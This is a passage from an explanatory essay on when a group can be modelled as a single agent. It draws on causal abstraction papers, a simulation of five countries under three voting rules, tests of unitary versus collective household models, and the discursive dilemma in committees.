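Whether a group counts as one agent can depend on which notion of rationality is used. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents share a utility function and each chooses between two options. Suppose, for instance, that two coworkers each choose between an old and a new file format. Both get a utility of 1 if they both choose the old format, 2 if they both choose the new one, and 0 if their choices differ.

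If each colleague picks the best response to the other's choice, they may get stuck with the old format, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new one. The two models have different sets of possible outcomes, so the single agent is not a valid replacement for the pair. If each colleague instead chooses assuming the other will adapt, both pick the new format and the replacement becomes valid. The colleagues have the same goal in both cases.

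The method in *Discovering Agents* would treat these colleagues as one agent in either case, because it groups decisions that serve the same utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mistake in a similar example, where a human and a robot assistant share a utility but only the human observes the human's preferences. The method still assigns all their decisions to one agent. This formal procedure has over-attribution built in, because agents that share a goal may still know different things or fail to coordinate.

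The modeller also decides which variables to include, and different choices can give different but reasonable answers about which variable is the decision and which is the goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it and whether its reading is correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller instead leaves out whether the reading is correct.

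The translation between the models may be the most dangerous choice. Jørgensen and colleagues require it to respect the matching of variables, but any further restrictions on how interventions translate are left to each application. A very flexible translation could compute what the members of a group will do, then assign the group whatever goal makes that outcome best. The one-agent model would then pass every test, even though the translation had made all the predictions.

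*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can be in neural networks. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. It also reports a perfect match between language models with random, untrained settings and an algorithm for a language task that the models could not do.

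Allowing only simple translations partly solves the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to a language model one extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing else in the model uses this unit. A simple linear translation can still combine it with a separate part of the model that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Experiments using that translation then wrongly suggest that the person's gender determines the verb. They found similar false matches in real models, both for grammar and for adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

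The lever example avoids this problem because its translation leaves the lever, the light and the reward unchanged. Larger groups often need a translation fitted to data, as the simulated countries in the same paper do. In those cases, an analyst should limit the translation before looking at the results, then test it on interventions not used in the fitting. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which translations to allow is best studied together with how well the resulting explanations predict new cases.

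## Five simulated countries under three voting rules

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* simulates five countries whose citizens, 1,000 in total, vote on how much to pollute. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond changed what the citizens wanted and checked whether treating each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels.

A model like this could save computing time, or help when nobody can run new experiments on the citizens. It could also predict, for example, how one country would react if another adopted a certain policy. The simulation is a proof of concept, and its designers chose simplicity over realism.

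### From citizens' wants to pollution levels

Each citizen gains from pollution at home up to a point and loses from the world's total. If *q* is the home country's pollution and *Q* is the total for all five countries, a citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², with *a*, *b* and *d* differing from person to person. The one-agent description gives a whole country a utility of the same form:

*Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*².

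The simulation derives pollution levels from utilities using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The players are all the citizens in the detailed model and the five countries in the one-agent description.

A country has found its best level when a little more pollution would neither help nor hurt it, which happens when *A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0. Rearranging gives

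*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*,

so a country pollutes less when the world total is higher. Adding this up over all the countries gives

*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*/*B*) / (1 + Σ(*D*/*B*)).

Suppose two countries both have *A* = 4, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1. Then *Q* is ½ × 8 / 3, or 4/3, and each country emits 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. If a campaign lowers *A* to 3 in the first country, the total, *Q*, falls to 7/6. The first country now emits 1/3 and the second emits 5/6, more than before, although nobody in the second country has changed their mind.

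Each of these two countries is an agent, but together they do not behave like one. In the original example, a single agent maximizing combined utility would have each country emit 0.4. Each country's utility would rise from 0.44 to 0.8, but each could then gain by polluting more.

### The voting rules

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Payments remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the usual version, each citizen pays for the loss their report causes the others.

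Under median voting, each citizen names a level and the median is chosen. Suppose three citizens, who differ only in *a*, want levels of 1, 2 and 6. The median is 2, while VCG chooses the average, 3. If the third citizen's preferred level drops to 3, the median stays at 2 but the VCG level falls to 2.

Under random dictatorship, chance picks one citizen from each country, and the five dictators' utility functions determine the pollution levels.

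A country that votes by VCG fits the one-agent description exactly, because the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, with *A*, *B* and *D* equal to the sums of *a*, *b* and *d*. A country that votes by median acts like its median voter, so it also fits as long as the median voter stays the same person. A change in preferences can make someone else the median voter, and that person's concern about world pollution may be different.

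### Learning what a country wants

The experimenters changed preferences by lowering each citizen's *a*, as a tax or a campaign might. Before the change, *a* ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The reductions ranged from 0 to 0.1, and their average differed in each country. Using the one-agent description then required translating these 1,000 reductions into new utilities for the five countries.

The equilibrium depends only on the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B*, but one observed vote gives one equation per country for these two unknowns. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore estimated the ratios separately. For each country, they ran ten simulations that varied only foreigners' preferences and measured how the country's pollution changed with the world total. In the two-country example, the campaign in the first country lowers the total by 1/6 and raises the second country's pollution by 1/6, so the second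 country's *D*/*B* is 1.

They assumed that changes in preferences affect only *A*/*B*, which is true for VCG but may not be for the other rules. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of reductions to calculate *A*/*B* for all five countries from each set. The equilibrium formula turned the network's output into predicted pollution levels, and training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and simulated levels.

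The final test used 500 new sets. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and simulated pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change. For random dictatorship, these levels are averages over many possible dictators.

| Voting rule | Error of the no-change baseline | Error of the one-agent description | One-agent error compared with the baseline |
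|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95 per cent lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89 per cent lower |
| Random dictatorship | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9 per cent higher |

With average citizens, total pollution under VCG would be about 8.3 before any change. The one-agent errors for VCG and median voting are therefore under 2 per cent of the total, while the baseline is off by about 15 per cent. The one-agent description is exact for VCG, so its error there comes entirely from the network's imperfect learning. Some of the error for median voting probably has the same cause.

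### Losing little and predicting better

The baseline is weak because it contains no citizens or voting rule and does not account for the change whose effects it is supposed to predict. The one-agent description beats this baseline by 95 per cent, which shows that it captures most of the effect of the change, but not that it is better than a model of the citizens.

The detailed model produced the pollution levels that count as correct, so its own error under VCG and median voting is practically zero, and the one-agent description could at best match it. The experiment measures how much accuracy we lose by replacing 1,000 citizens with five countries, and under two of the rules we lose very little. That is useful to know if the detailed model is too slow to run, though here the whole experiment takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

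The approach comes from *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), in which Dyer, Bishop and colleagues built substitutes that take less computation than the epidemic simulation they replace. They trained some substitutes on runs with and without lockdowns, and others only on runs without. On new runs that included lockdowns, the best type of substitute had an average log loss of about 2,000 when trained on both kinds of run and 8,400 when trained only on runs without lockdowns. In one example, the substitute trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. However, training without lockdowns gave slightly better results on runs without lockdowns, so a test on those runs alone would have favoured the model that was worse at predicting the effects of a lockdown. The 500 test cases in the voting experiment came from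 the same distribution as the training cases, so they don't show how accurate the countries' fitted utilities would be under a different kind of change, such as one that affects only the citizens who want the most pollution.

### How much the translation does

The neural network takes the change to every citizen's preferences as input and has about 260,000 adjustable numbers. Only 3,000 numbers define the citizens themselves, three each. So the one-agent description, together with its translation, is much longer than the description it replaces.

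The translation can also fit any pollution levels, because once *D*/*B* is fixed, setting *A*/*B* to 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*) reproduces them. For example, if *D*/*B* is 1 in two countries that emit 1 and 0.5, then values of 5 and 4 for *A*/*B* make those levels an equilibrium, however the countries arrived at them. A network that could predict pollution directly from the citizens' preferences could also produce these values, so a good match doesn't by itself show that the countries are agents. Sutter and colleagues found that as language models were trained further, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so we may learn more from finding the simplest translation that works than from knowing that one exists.

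Under VCG, a very simple one-agent description works. A country's *A*/*B* falls in proportion to the sum of its own citizens' reductions, so each country needs three numbers: its original *A*/*B*, how fast that ratio falls, and its *D*/*B*. Five countries need 15. An aggregate description without goals can make exactly the same predictions, because each country's pollution is a linear function of the five national sums. But it needs six numbers per country, or 30 in all, and adding a sixth country would change most of them. The one-agent description would need only three more numbers and could keep the other 15. Under this voting rule, treating countries as agents therefore gives a shorter description that is easier to extend, though the reported errors don't show this advantage.

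A stricter experiment would let each country's *A*/*B* depend only on its own citizens. Then, if preferences changed only abroad, the translation could not adjust the country's utility, and the equilibrium formula alone would have to predict the country's response. The simulations used to estimate *D*/*B* are already close to this experiment. Under VCG, they recovered the true value perfectly, which is better evidence that those countries act as agents than the small final error is.

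### A different dictator each time

Under random dictatorship, the country does exactly what the chosen dictator wants, and the equilibrium formula holds with that person's own *a*, *b* and *d*. In any single vote, a dictatorship therefore fits the one-agent description at least as well as a country that votes by median, so the rule alone does not show that some countries are not agents.

In one version of the two-country example, the first country has two citizens, one with *A* = 4 and one with *A* = 2. If the citizen with *A* = 4 is the dictator, both countries emit 2/3. If the citizen with *A* = 2 is the dictator, the first country emits 0 and the other emits 1. A forecaster who doesn't know which citizen is the dictator might predict 1/3 for the first country, but it never emits that amount. Any other forecast between 0 and 2/3 has the same average error, 1/3. Knowing everything about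 both citizens doesn't help, because the forecaster still doesn't know the result of the draw.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the simulation. The campaigns lower *a* by about 10 per cent on average, whereas *a*/*b* can be more than three times as high for one citizen as for another in the same country. Most of the error must therefore come from the draw, and even a perfect model of the citizens would probably do only slightly better than the baseline without the result of the draw as an input.

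The one-agent description did worse than the baseline, probably because the network had so many adjustable numbers and only 1,000 random outcomes to learn from that it fitted some of the noise. Treating countries as agents can't be the reason, because with a suitable fixed *A*/*B* for each country, the one-agent description would have made exactly the baseline's predictions.

Redrawing the dictators also interferes with estimating *D*/*B*. A dictator who likes pollution raises both the country's level and the world total, which hides the country's tendency to cut back when the total rises. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore used the average of the citizens' own *d*/*b* instead. As an alternative, they suggest keeping the dictator fixed within each set of simulations, estimating the ratio, and averaging over several dictators.

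Fixing the dictators would also help answer the larger question. If the one-agent description predicted well with the same dictators throughout and failed only when they were redrawn, the problem would be that the agent keeps changing. A forecaster could then describe the first country in the example as an agent with *A* = 4 half the time and *A* = 2 the other half. This forecast gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its log loss is 1 bit per vote, the lowest possible without knowing the draw. Unlike mean absolute error, log loss rewards a forecast for stating the two possibilities correctly.

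### A contest between the two levels

Testing whether the one-agent description ever predicts better would require fitting both descriptions to the same evidence. One team could fit utilities for the countries, while another fitted a model of the citizens and the voting rule without access to the simulation's code or the citizens' true preferences. Both would get the same training votes, the same information about each change and the same computing time. Each team would then give probabilities for votes that neither had used, including votes after new kinds of change, and the team with the lower log loss would have the better description for prediction. For random dictatorship, the teams would run the test once with fixed dictators and once with newly drawn ones.

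The second team could adapt a method that Cozzi, Pangallo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks*. Their program learns how each simulated individual responds to its neighbours, including the random part of the response, by observing several possible next steps from the same starting point. They tested it on a model of segregated neighbourhoods and a model of predators and prey. After training on the first 10 time steps, it accurately forecast overall patterns in the next 25. However, the method requires data on individuals and on who interacts with whom.

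Under VCG, the country model and the citizen model should predict about equally well, since only national sums affect the result. Under median voting, the citizen model could predict better by estimating which citizens are near the middle. But 1,000 training votes provide only 5,000 pollution levels from which to estimate up to 3,000 numbers about citizens. With fewer votes, the country model might well predict better, even though the citizen model has the right structure.

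Economic forecasters also choose between modelling a total and modelling its parts. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) compared a single equation for total British employment with separate equations for 40 industries. The separate equations did much better for the economy as a whole, but the single equation was marginally better within manufacturing. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) considers whether to forecast the cost of renewable electricity directly or from its components. The components contain more information, but each one adds estimation error, and there were too few data for a statistically significant result.

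Neither comparison treats the total as having a goal. Macroeconomics comes closer, because its standard models typically use representative agents, such as one household that stands for all households. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for simulating many different households and firms, reports that one such simulation's short-term forecasts were competitive with those of the standard models. These simulations often need more computing power and more extensive calibration, so the result could differ if both kinds of model had equal computing time.

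## Households tested as one consumer and as two

Economists have treated groups of people as single consumers since at least the 1930s, and they have probably tested this on households for longer than on any other real group. Unlike the simulated voters, real families have unknown preferences, so economists have to judge both descriptions by what the families buy.

Economists call the one-agent description of a household the unitary model. It gives the whole household one utility function, which would be right if all its members wanted the same things or if one of them made every decision. Pierre-André Chiappori introduced the main component-level alternative, the collective model, in 1988. It gives each partner a separate utility function and assumes only that the couple's choices are efficient, meaning that no other use of the same money would make one partner better off without making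 the other worse off. The partners may reach those choices by bargaining, taking turns or following custom.

An efficient couple acts as if it were maximising

*U*<sub>A</sub> + *μU*<sub>B</sub>,

where *μ* is the influence of partner B relative to partner A. If *μ* never changes, this sum is itself a single utility function, so the unitary model is a special case of the collective one. The two models can differ in what they predict about the household's purchases only if something shifts *μ*, such as a change in prices or in who earns the money.

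### Coffee and tea

Suppose a woman living alone buys coffee, tea and rice. The price of tea rises by ten cents a packet, and she receives just enough extra money to stay as well off as before. She then buys two more packets of coffee a month. If the price of coffee had risen by ten cents a packet instead, again with compensation, she would have bought two more packets of tea a month. The two increases have to be equal, a property called Slutsky symmetry.

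The reason is that the compensation for raising both prices can't depend on which one rises first. If tea goes up first, the second step costs more than it otherwise would, because she is by then buying two extra packets of coffee. If coffee goes up first, the second step costs more because of the extra tea. The total is the same either way, so the extra coffee must equal the extra tea. In symbols, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of good *i* that she buys, *p*<sub>j</sub> is the price of good *j* and *x* is her budget. The compensated response is

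*S*<sub>ij</sub> = ∂*q*<sub>i</sub>/∂*p*<sub>j</sub> + *q*<sub>j</sub> ∂*q*<sub>i</sub>/∂*x*,

and symmetry means that *S*<sub>ij</sub> = *S*<sub>ji</sub>. (The example includes rice because with only two goods, symmetry holds automatically for anyone who spends the whole budget and responds only to relative prices.)

A couple can break this rule even if each partner is perfectly consistent. In *Decision-making by households*, Hotz, Peet and Thomas (2010) describe a farm household in which each person grows a different crop. When the price of a crop rises, the person who grows it would do better outside the household, and so gains influence within it. Suppose Ann grows tea and Ben grows rice. When Ann gains influence, the couple buys one less packet of coffee and one more of tea, and when Ben gains influence, they do the reverse. The table adds these shifts to the responses of a single consumer,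 assuming all three goods cost the same per packet.

| Change in packets bought | Coffee price rises | Tea price rises | Rice price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tea | 2 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Rice | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A rise in the price of tea now makes the household buy one more packet of coffee, while a rise in the price of coffee still makes it buy two more packets of tea, so the table is no longer symmetric. A price can affect the bargaining only by moving *μ*, so the extra change in each column is a multiple of "one less coffee, one more tea". The multiple is 0 for the coffee price, 1 for the tea price and −1 for the rice price. Because the columns are all multiples of one column, the extra changes form a matrix of rank one.

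The collective model therefore predicts that a couple's matrix of responses is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one. With three decision-makers there are two relative weights, so the second matrix can have rank two, and each further decision-maker can add one to the rank. Economists can't observe the two matrices separately, but they can cancel the symmetric one by subtracting the transpose of the response matrix from the response matrix. The remainder has rank zero under the unitary model and at most two for an efficient couple. A remainder of rank four would refute the collective model for a couple, but the remainder can reach that rank only if the data cover at least five goods.

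### Who receives the money

The unitary model also predicts income pooling, which means that once total spending is fixed, what the household buys doesn't depend on which partner received the income. Testing this prediction can come close to an intervention, because a government can change which partner receives a benefit and see whether the family buys different things.

Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004) argued in *Collective and unitary models* that a failure of pooling does not refute the unitary model, because pooling and symmetry can fail separately. Economists often treat such a failure as a refutation.

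| What changes the partners' influence | Income pooling | Slutsky symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or the budget, and who earns | Fails | Fails |
| Prices or the budget only | Holds | Fails |
| Who earns only | Fails | Holds |
| Nothing | Holds | Holds |

The third row might describe a couple in which the higher earner has more say. At any given division of earnings, the couple has one utility function and responds to prices as a single consumer would, but the function changes when one partner gets a raise. Browning and colleagues call this household unitary and acknowledge that many researchers would not. They doubt that any real couple fits the second row, in which the partners pool their income but have no single utility function. Together, the two rows show that pooling is neither sufficient nor necessary for a single utility function.

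For prediction, what the forecaster has to know matters more than whether the household is called one agent or two. Describing the third household as one agent works only if the forecaster uses both partners' payslips to update the household's goal, much as predicting the simulated dictatorships required knowing the result of each draw.

Two people with different tastes can also look like one consumer. If both partners would spend an extra dollar the same way, moving a dollar from one to the other doesn't change the household's total purchases. Such a couple would satisfy both pooling and symmetry no matter how influence shifted between the partners.

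### Canadian couples and single people

In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) applied these tests to a series of Canadian household spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they also rejected income pooling for couples. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

The single people serve as a control. To test symmetry, an economist has to assume an equation for how spending depends on prices and income. If the equation is wrong or the survey recorded prices badly, symmetry may fail even if every household behaves exactly as one consumer. Those faults ought to affect single people too, and for them the unitary and collective models are the same. Since the single people passed the test, the couples' failure probably came from treating two people as one.

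This control would be less convincing if single people and couples wanted very different things, because the same equation might then suit one group and not the other. Their preferences do seem to differ. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) replaces two spouses' preferences with those revealed by two single people's purchases, then checks whether the couple's purchases could still be efficient. If single and partnered people have the same mix of preferences, enough combinations of a couple and two single people must pass this check to account for all the households in the data. Using Dutch, Russian and Spanish panels, Hubner rejected the hypothesis that the mix is the same.

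Living together may change what people want, or people with certain tastes may be more likely to find partners. Either effect could mislead economists who use single people's purchases to infer what each spouse wants. The Canadian control is less affected, because it requires single people to choose consistently, not to have the same preferences as married people.

### Where the two-person model also fails

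The collective model doesn't fit every group of households, but it has become standard in the field. *Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026) still presents it as a coherent framework for modelling decisions within households.

Hotz and colleagues used a survey of about 4,500 households in Central Java, Indonesia, covering ten categories of goods. Their test did not reject symmetry at the usual 5 per cent level for homes with one adult, but clearly rejected it for all other homes. They then divided the larger households into groups and applied three tests of rank. Two of the tests rejected efficiency for homes with exactly two adults, and all three rejected it for homes with two adults and children.

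These results are less firm than the paper's conclusion suggests. One of the rank tests also rejected efficiency for the control group of people living alone, who have nobody to bargain with, which casts doubt on that test. In the finer division, symmetry failed even for single adults, though by much less than for the other groups. Under a stricter threshold that allows for the large sample, symmetry would not have failed for any group. The number of adults may also be a poor guide to the number of decision-makers. Some evidence suggests that single adults had help from others with decisions after a drought or an infestation, while larger households left decisions to fewer people.

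Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid cash to poor mothers on conditions such as sending their children to school, and its evaluators chose at random which villages would get the money first. Angelucci and Garlick (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregation*, used over 25,000 observations of eligible households in 506 villages to see how the payments changed the shares of spending on 13 types of goods. They also used the proportion of women in the local population, since a wife may have less influence where her husband could more easily find another partner.

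The collective model allows both factors to affect purchases, but only by changing *μ*. If the payments change the share spent on fruit by twice as much as a given change in the proportion of women does, they must also change the share spent on meat by twice as much. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, show that when prices don't vary, this proportionality is the model's only testable prediction about household purchases. A study with constant prices and only one such factor therefore can't reject the model.

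In Mexico, the unitary model failed by a wide margin both for households whose head was younger than the median age of 39 and for those whose head was older. The collective model failed only for the younger group, with a test statistic of 19.97 compared with 12.43 for the older group. That rejection is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it disappears in one of the four versions of the analysis. The paper's abstract reverses the results for the two age groups. Angelucci and Garlick found a clearer split, 25.65 against 11.52, when they divided the households using an index of the spouses' age gap, the head's education and the husband's age.

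The payments may also have done more than shift influence within the household, because mothers had to attend classes on health and nutrition. Families in the programme spent a larger share of their money on fruit and meat, and a single consumer who had taken the classes might have done the same. Angelucci and Garlick cite evidence from towns against this explanation, but a better test would be to pay fathers the same amount in some villages, with the same classes.

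A household that fails both tests may still be predictable. Each partner may be doing what is best for himself or herself, given what the other does. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, worked out how to test this third model, and found that a household can satisfy its conditions but not those of the collective model, or the reverse.

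### How much each model allows

Every household that fits the unitary model also fits the collective model, so the collective model's pass rate on the same data can't be lower. Minimum description length would penalise the collective model for its extra parameters. Economists correct for its flexibility in another way, by checking how easily random behaviour would have passed the same test.

They usually apply it to revealed-preference tests, which don't assume any equation for spending. In *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011) give an example that can be applied to a couple with €5 to spend each week. In the first week, wine costs €2 a bottle and juice €1, and the couple buys two bottles of wine and one of juice. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the couple buys one bottle of wine and two of juice. Each week,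 the couple could have bought the other week's basket for €4. A single consumer who prefers more to less can't have preferred each basket to the other.

Two consumers could easily have made these purchases. Suppose Ann drinks only wine and Ben drinks only juice. Ann had €4 of the money in the first week and €1 in the second, and each bought as much of their drink as they could.

In *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009) applied tests of this kind to Russian households observed eight times between 1994 and 2003. They tested each household separately, so they didn't have to assume that households have similar tastes. All 108 single people passed the one-consumer test, while 31 of the 148 couples failed it. All the couples passed the collective test.

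Cherchye and colleagues then simulated 1,000 random spending patterns for each couple, with the same budgets and prices, and 12.6 per cent of these failed the one-consumer test. If the couples had spent at random, about 19 of the 148 would have failed, fewer than the 31 that did. None of the 108 single people failed, whereas roughly 14 would have failed by spending at random if the test was about as hard for them as for the couples.

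The collective model's perfect record is also weak evidence for it, because random patterns of choices almost always pass. In the loosest version, one partner or the other controls all the money on each occasion, and only about one random pattern in 2,000 fails. A stricter version gives one partner 40 per cent of the budget and the other 60, and lets them swap shares. Every couple passed this version too, but only 2.15 per cent of random patterns failed it.

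Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on the sample as a whole. If 148 couples spent at random, there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one breaking the 40–60 version, but none of the real couples did. This is fair evidence that the couples were not all spending at random. We learn very little from it about any particular couple, and the model would not help much in forecasting what that couple will buy next.

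Bruyneel and colleagues combine the two considerations in a single score, which they take from the economists Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford:

score = share of random behaviour that fails − share of real behaviour that fails.

A model scores zero if it allows all behaviour, and 100 per cent if real households always pass it and random behaviour always fails it. Bruyneel and colleagues used the score in an experiment with 51 pairs of students, who were friends or romantic partners. Each pair divided €10 among wine, orange juice and M&Ms at nine different sets of prices, and said how much of each item was for each person. The students also made the same nine choices alone. The table also includes scores for the Russian couples, calculated with the same formula.

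| Who was tested, and as what | Passed (%) | Random behaviour that failed (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian couples as one consumer | 79.1 | 12.6 | −8.3 |
| Russian couples as two, with a 40–60 split | 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Individual students as one consumer | 92.2 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| Student pairs as one consumer | 90.2 | 82.1 | 72.3 |
| Student pairs as two, with fixed influence | 62.7 | 97.4 | 60.2 |
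| Student pairs as two, with slightly varying influence and small errors | 96.1 | 92.4 | 88.4 |

Only scores from the same study are comparable. The Russian simulations drew spending shares at random, while the student simulations drew from other students' actual choices. The experimenters also kept the budget fixed and varied prices widely, which makes inconsistent choices much easier to detect than in eight rounds of a household survey.

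For the Russian couples, the two-consumer description scores higher, but its score is barely above zero. Many of their failures were also small. Allowing the budget split to vary between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent reduced the number of failing couples from 31 to 19, and between 45 and 55 per cent only one still failed. A single consumer who made slight mistakes, or small errors in the survey's record of purchases, might account for many of the same cases. Measurement error doesn't seem to undermine the collective model itself, since *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) allowed for it and did not reject a version in which couples plan over time.

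Among the students, the best two-consumer model beat the best one-consumer model by 16 points, but the two were not compared on equal terms. The two-consumer tests used the information about who would consume what, and the one-consumer tests did not. This is why random behaviour failed the two-consumer tests more often, even though the two-consumer model is normally the looser one. The best two-consumer model was also chosen from 30 versions, and the best one-consumer model from only three. Still, a two-consumer version with no limit on how influence could vary and no allowance for errors scored 75.4, about three points more than the one-consumer model.

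The one-consumer model fitted the pairs, who were sharing €10 of snacks, almost as well as it fitted the students choosing alone. It fitted the Russian couples, who were sharing a household budget over nine years, worse than it would have fitted random spending.

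## Committees that vote on connected questions

Economists have to infer what a household wants from what it buys, but a committee announces its views and often its reasons, so an observer can check whether they are consistent. They may be inconsistent even when each member's own views are consistent.

Suppose a university department will hire a candidate only if she is both a good teacher and a good researcher. Three members, Amy, Bill and Carol, vote on whether she is a good teacher (*p*), whether she is a good researcher (*q*), and whether she is both (*p and q*).

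| | *p* | *q* | *p and q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | true | true | true |
| Bill | true | false | false |
| Carol | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Premise-based procedure | true | true | true |
| Conclusion-based procedure | undecided | undecided | false |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p and q*". Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Pettit (2003) argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that it will arise for any group that commits itself to a purpose.

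Each member can hold one of four consistent sets of views about the candidate, so a committee of three has 64 possible combinations. The dilemma arises in only six of them, or about 9 per cent, where the majority views contradict each other. If all combinations were equally likely, the figure would rise towards 25 per cent as the committee grew.

The last two rows of the table show two ways to avoid the contradiction. Under the premise-based procedure, the members vote on *p* and *q*, and the committee accepts whatever follows, so it hires the candidate. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on "*p and q*", and the committee turns her down without deciding whether her teaching or her research is not good enough. Pettit has favoured a third approach, in which members see that the majority votes are inconsistent, discuss them and change some of their own votes.

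Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgments if it accepts any consistent views from members, counts all members equally, and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. Every solution therefore gives up at least one of these requirements. The premise-based procedure gives up the last one, because it ignores the votes on "*p and q*".

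### Views that most members reject

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued that a group has views of its own if it keeps its judgments consistent. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee accepts "*p and q*" although two of its three members reject it. List and Pettit don't claim that every group is an agent. If a dictator or a majority always decides, the group's view is just the view of that dictator or majority. A committee that sometimes overrules its majority to stay consistent seems to control its own beliefs, much like a person who notices a contradiction and corrects it.

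They also compare members to neurons. Many combinations of votes can produce the same decision, just as many arrangements of neurons can produce the same belief. In the example, 16 of the 64 combinations lead the committee to hire under the premise-based procedure. Someone who knows only that the committee thinks well of the candidate's teaching and research can predict the offer without knowing which of the 16 occurred.

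The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen similarly argues that organisations really have beliefs, and that people who explain social life only through individuals' beliefs and desires miss real patterns in roughly Dennett's sense. In her example, an observer might predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in petrol prices without following individual managers.

These arguments show that a one-agent description can be short and accurate, but not that a description of the members must miss something. An observer who asks the members only whether to hire will predict the wrong decision in six of the 64 combinations, while one who also asks about teaching and research, and knows the procedure, will be right in all 64. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's core argument is invalid. They infer that one can't predict a group's beliefs from facts about its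 members, partly because the group's belief about one proposition often depends on members' attitudes to others. But in the hiring committee, anyone who knows the members' attitudes and how the group's belief depends on them can predict that belief.

The one-agent description is most useful to someone who has the minutes but doesn't know the members. For example, a party that has voted against raising taxes and for a larger army will probably cut other spending, even if most of its members would rather not.

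The one-agent description is less useful when someone changes the procedure. If the department switches from the premise-based procedure to the conclusion-based one, the same members with the same opinions turn down the same candidate. A model of the members and their voting rule predicts this. Under the one-agent description, the committee has changed its mind without new evidence.

### Voting against what one believes

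So far everyone has voted honestly, but Moen (2019) argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have a reason not to. Some mainly want the group to judge the premises correctly, but others care most about the conclusion and may misreport their beliefs about the premises to get the conclusion they want.

Suppose the department uses the premise-based procedure, and Bill and Carol care most about preventing this appointment. If they vote honestly, the candidate gets the job. Bill can prevent this by voting that she is a bad teacher, because *p* then fails by two votes to one. Carol can do the same by voting that she is a bad researcher. Each may not know how the other will vote, and a vote against a premise can never help the candidate, so the safest choice for each is to reject both premises.

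| | *p* | *q* | *p and q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | true | true | true |
| Bill | false (believes true) | false | false |
| Carol | false | false (believes true) | false |
| Committee | false | false | false |

The committee now officially holds that she is bad at both teaching and research, although two of its three members think she teaches well and two think she is a good researcher.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, shows that members can also misreport their views under the conclusion-based procedure. Suppose Bill most wants the department to recognise that the candidate teaches well, and Carol most wants it to recognise the candidate's research. Accepting "*p and q*" would commit the department to both, so Bill and Carol vote to hire the candidate even though neither thinks the department should.

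| | Bill and Carol care most about a premise | Bill and Carol care most about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | hire | don't hire |
| Conclusion-based procedure | hire | don't hire |

In this example, the outcome depends on what Bill and Carol care about, not on the procedure. A forecaster who knows their opinions and the procedure, but assumes they vote honestly, gets two of the four cases wrong.

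Whoever sets the agenda also has power. If Bill wants the candidate rejected, he can arrange for the committee to vote only on whether to hire her. If he cares more about recognising her teaching, he can put the premises to a vote. Moen concludes that individuals control what the group decides, even when none of them holds all the views the group adopts.

### When a committee denies what its members know

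The intentional stance depends on an agent's beliefs being mostly true, because an observer works out what the agent ought to believe from the evidence around it. Moen argues that members undermine this when they misreport their beliefs. In his main example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, so they vote that greenhouse gases don't cause warming, and the party adopts a belief that all its members know to be false. An observer who expects the party to believe what the evidence shows will be wrong, and can see why by looking at what the members want.

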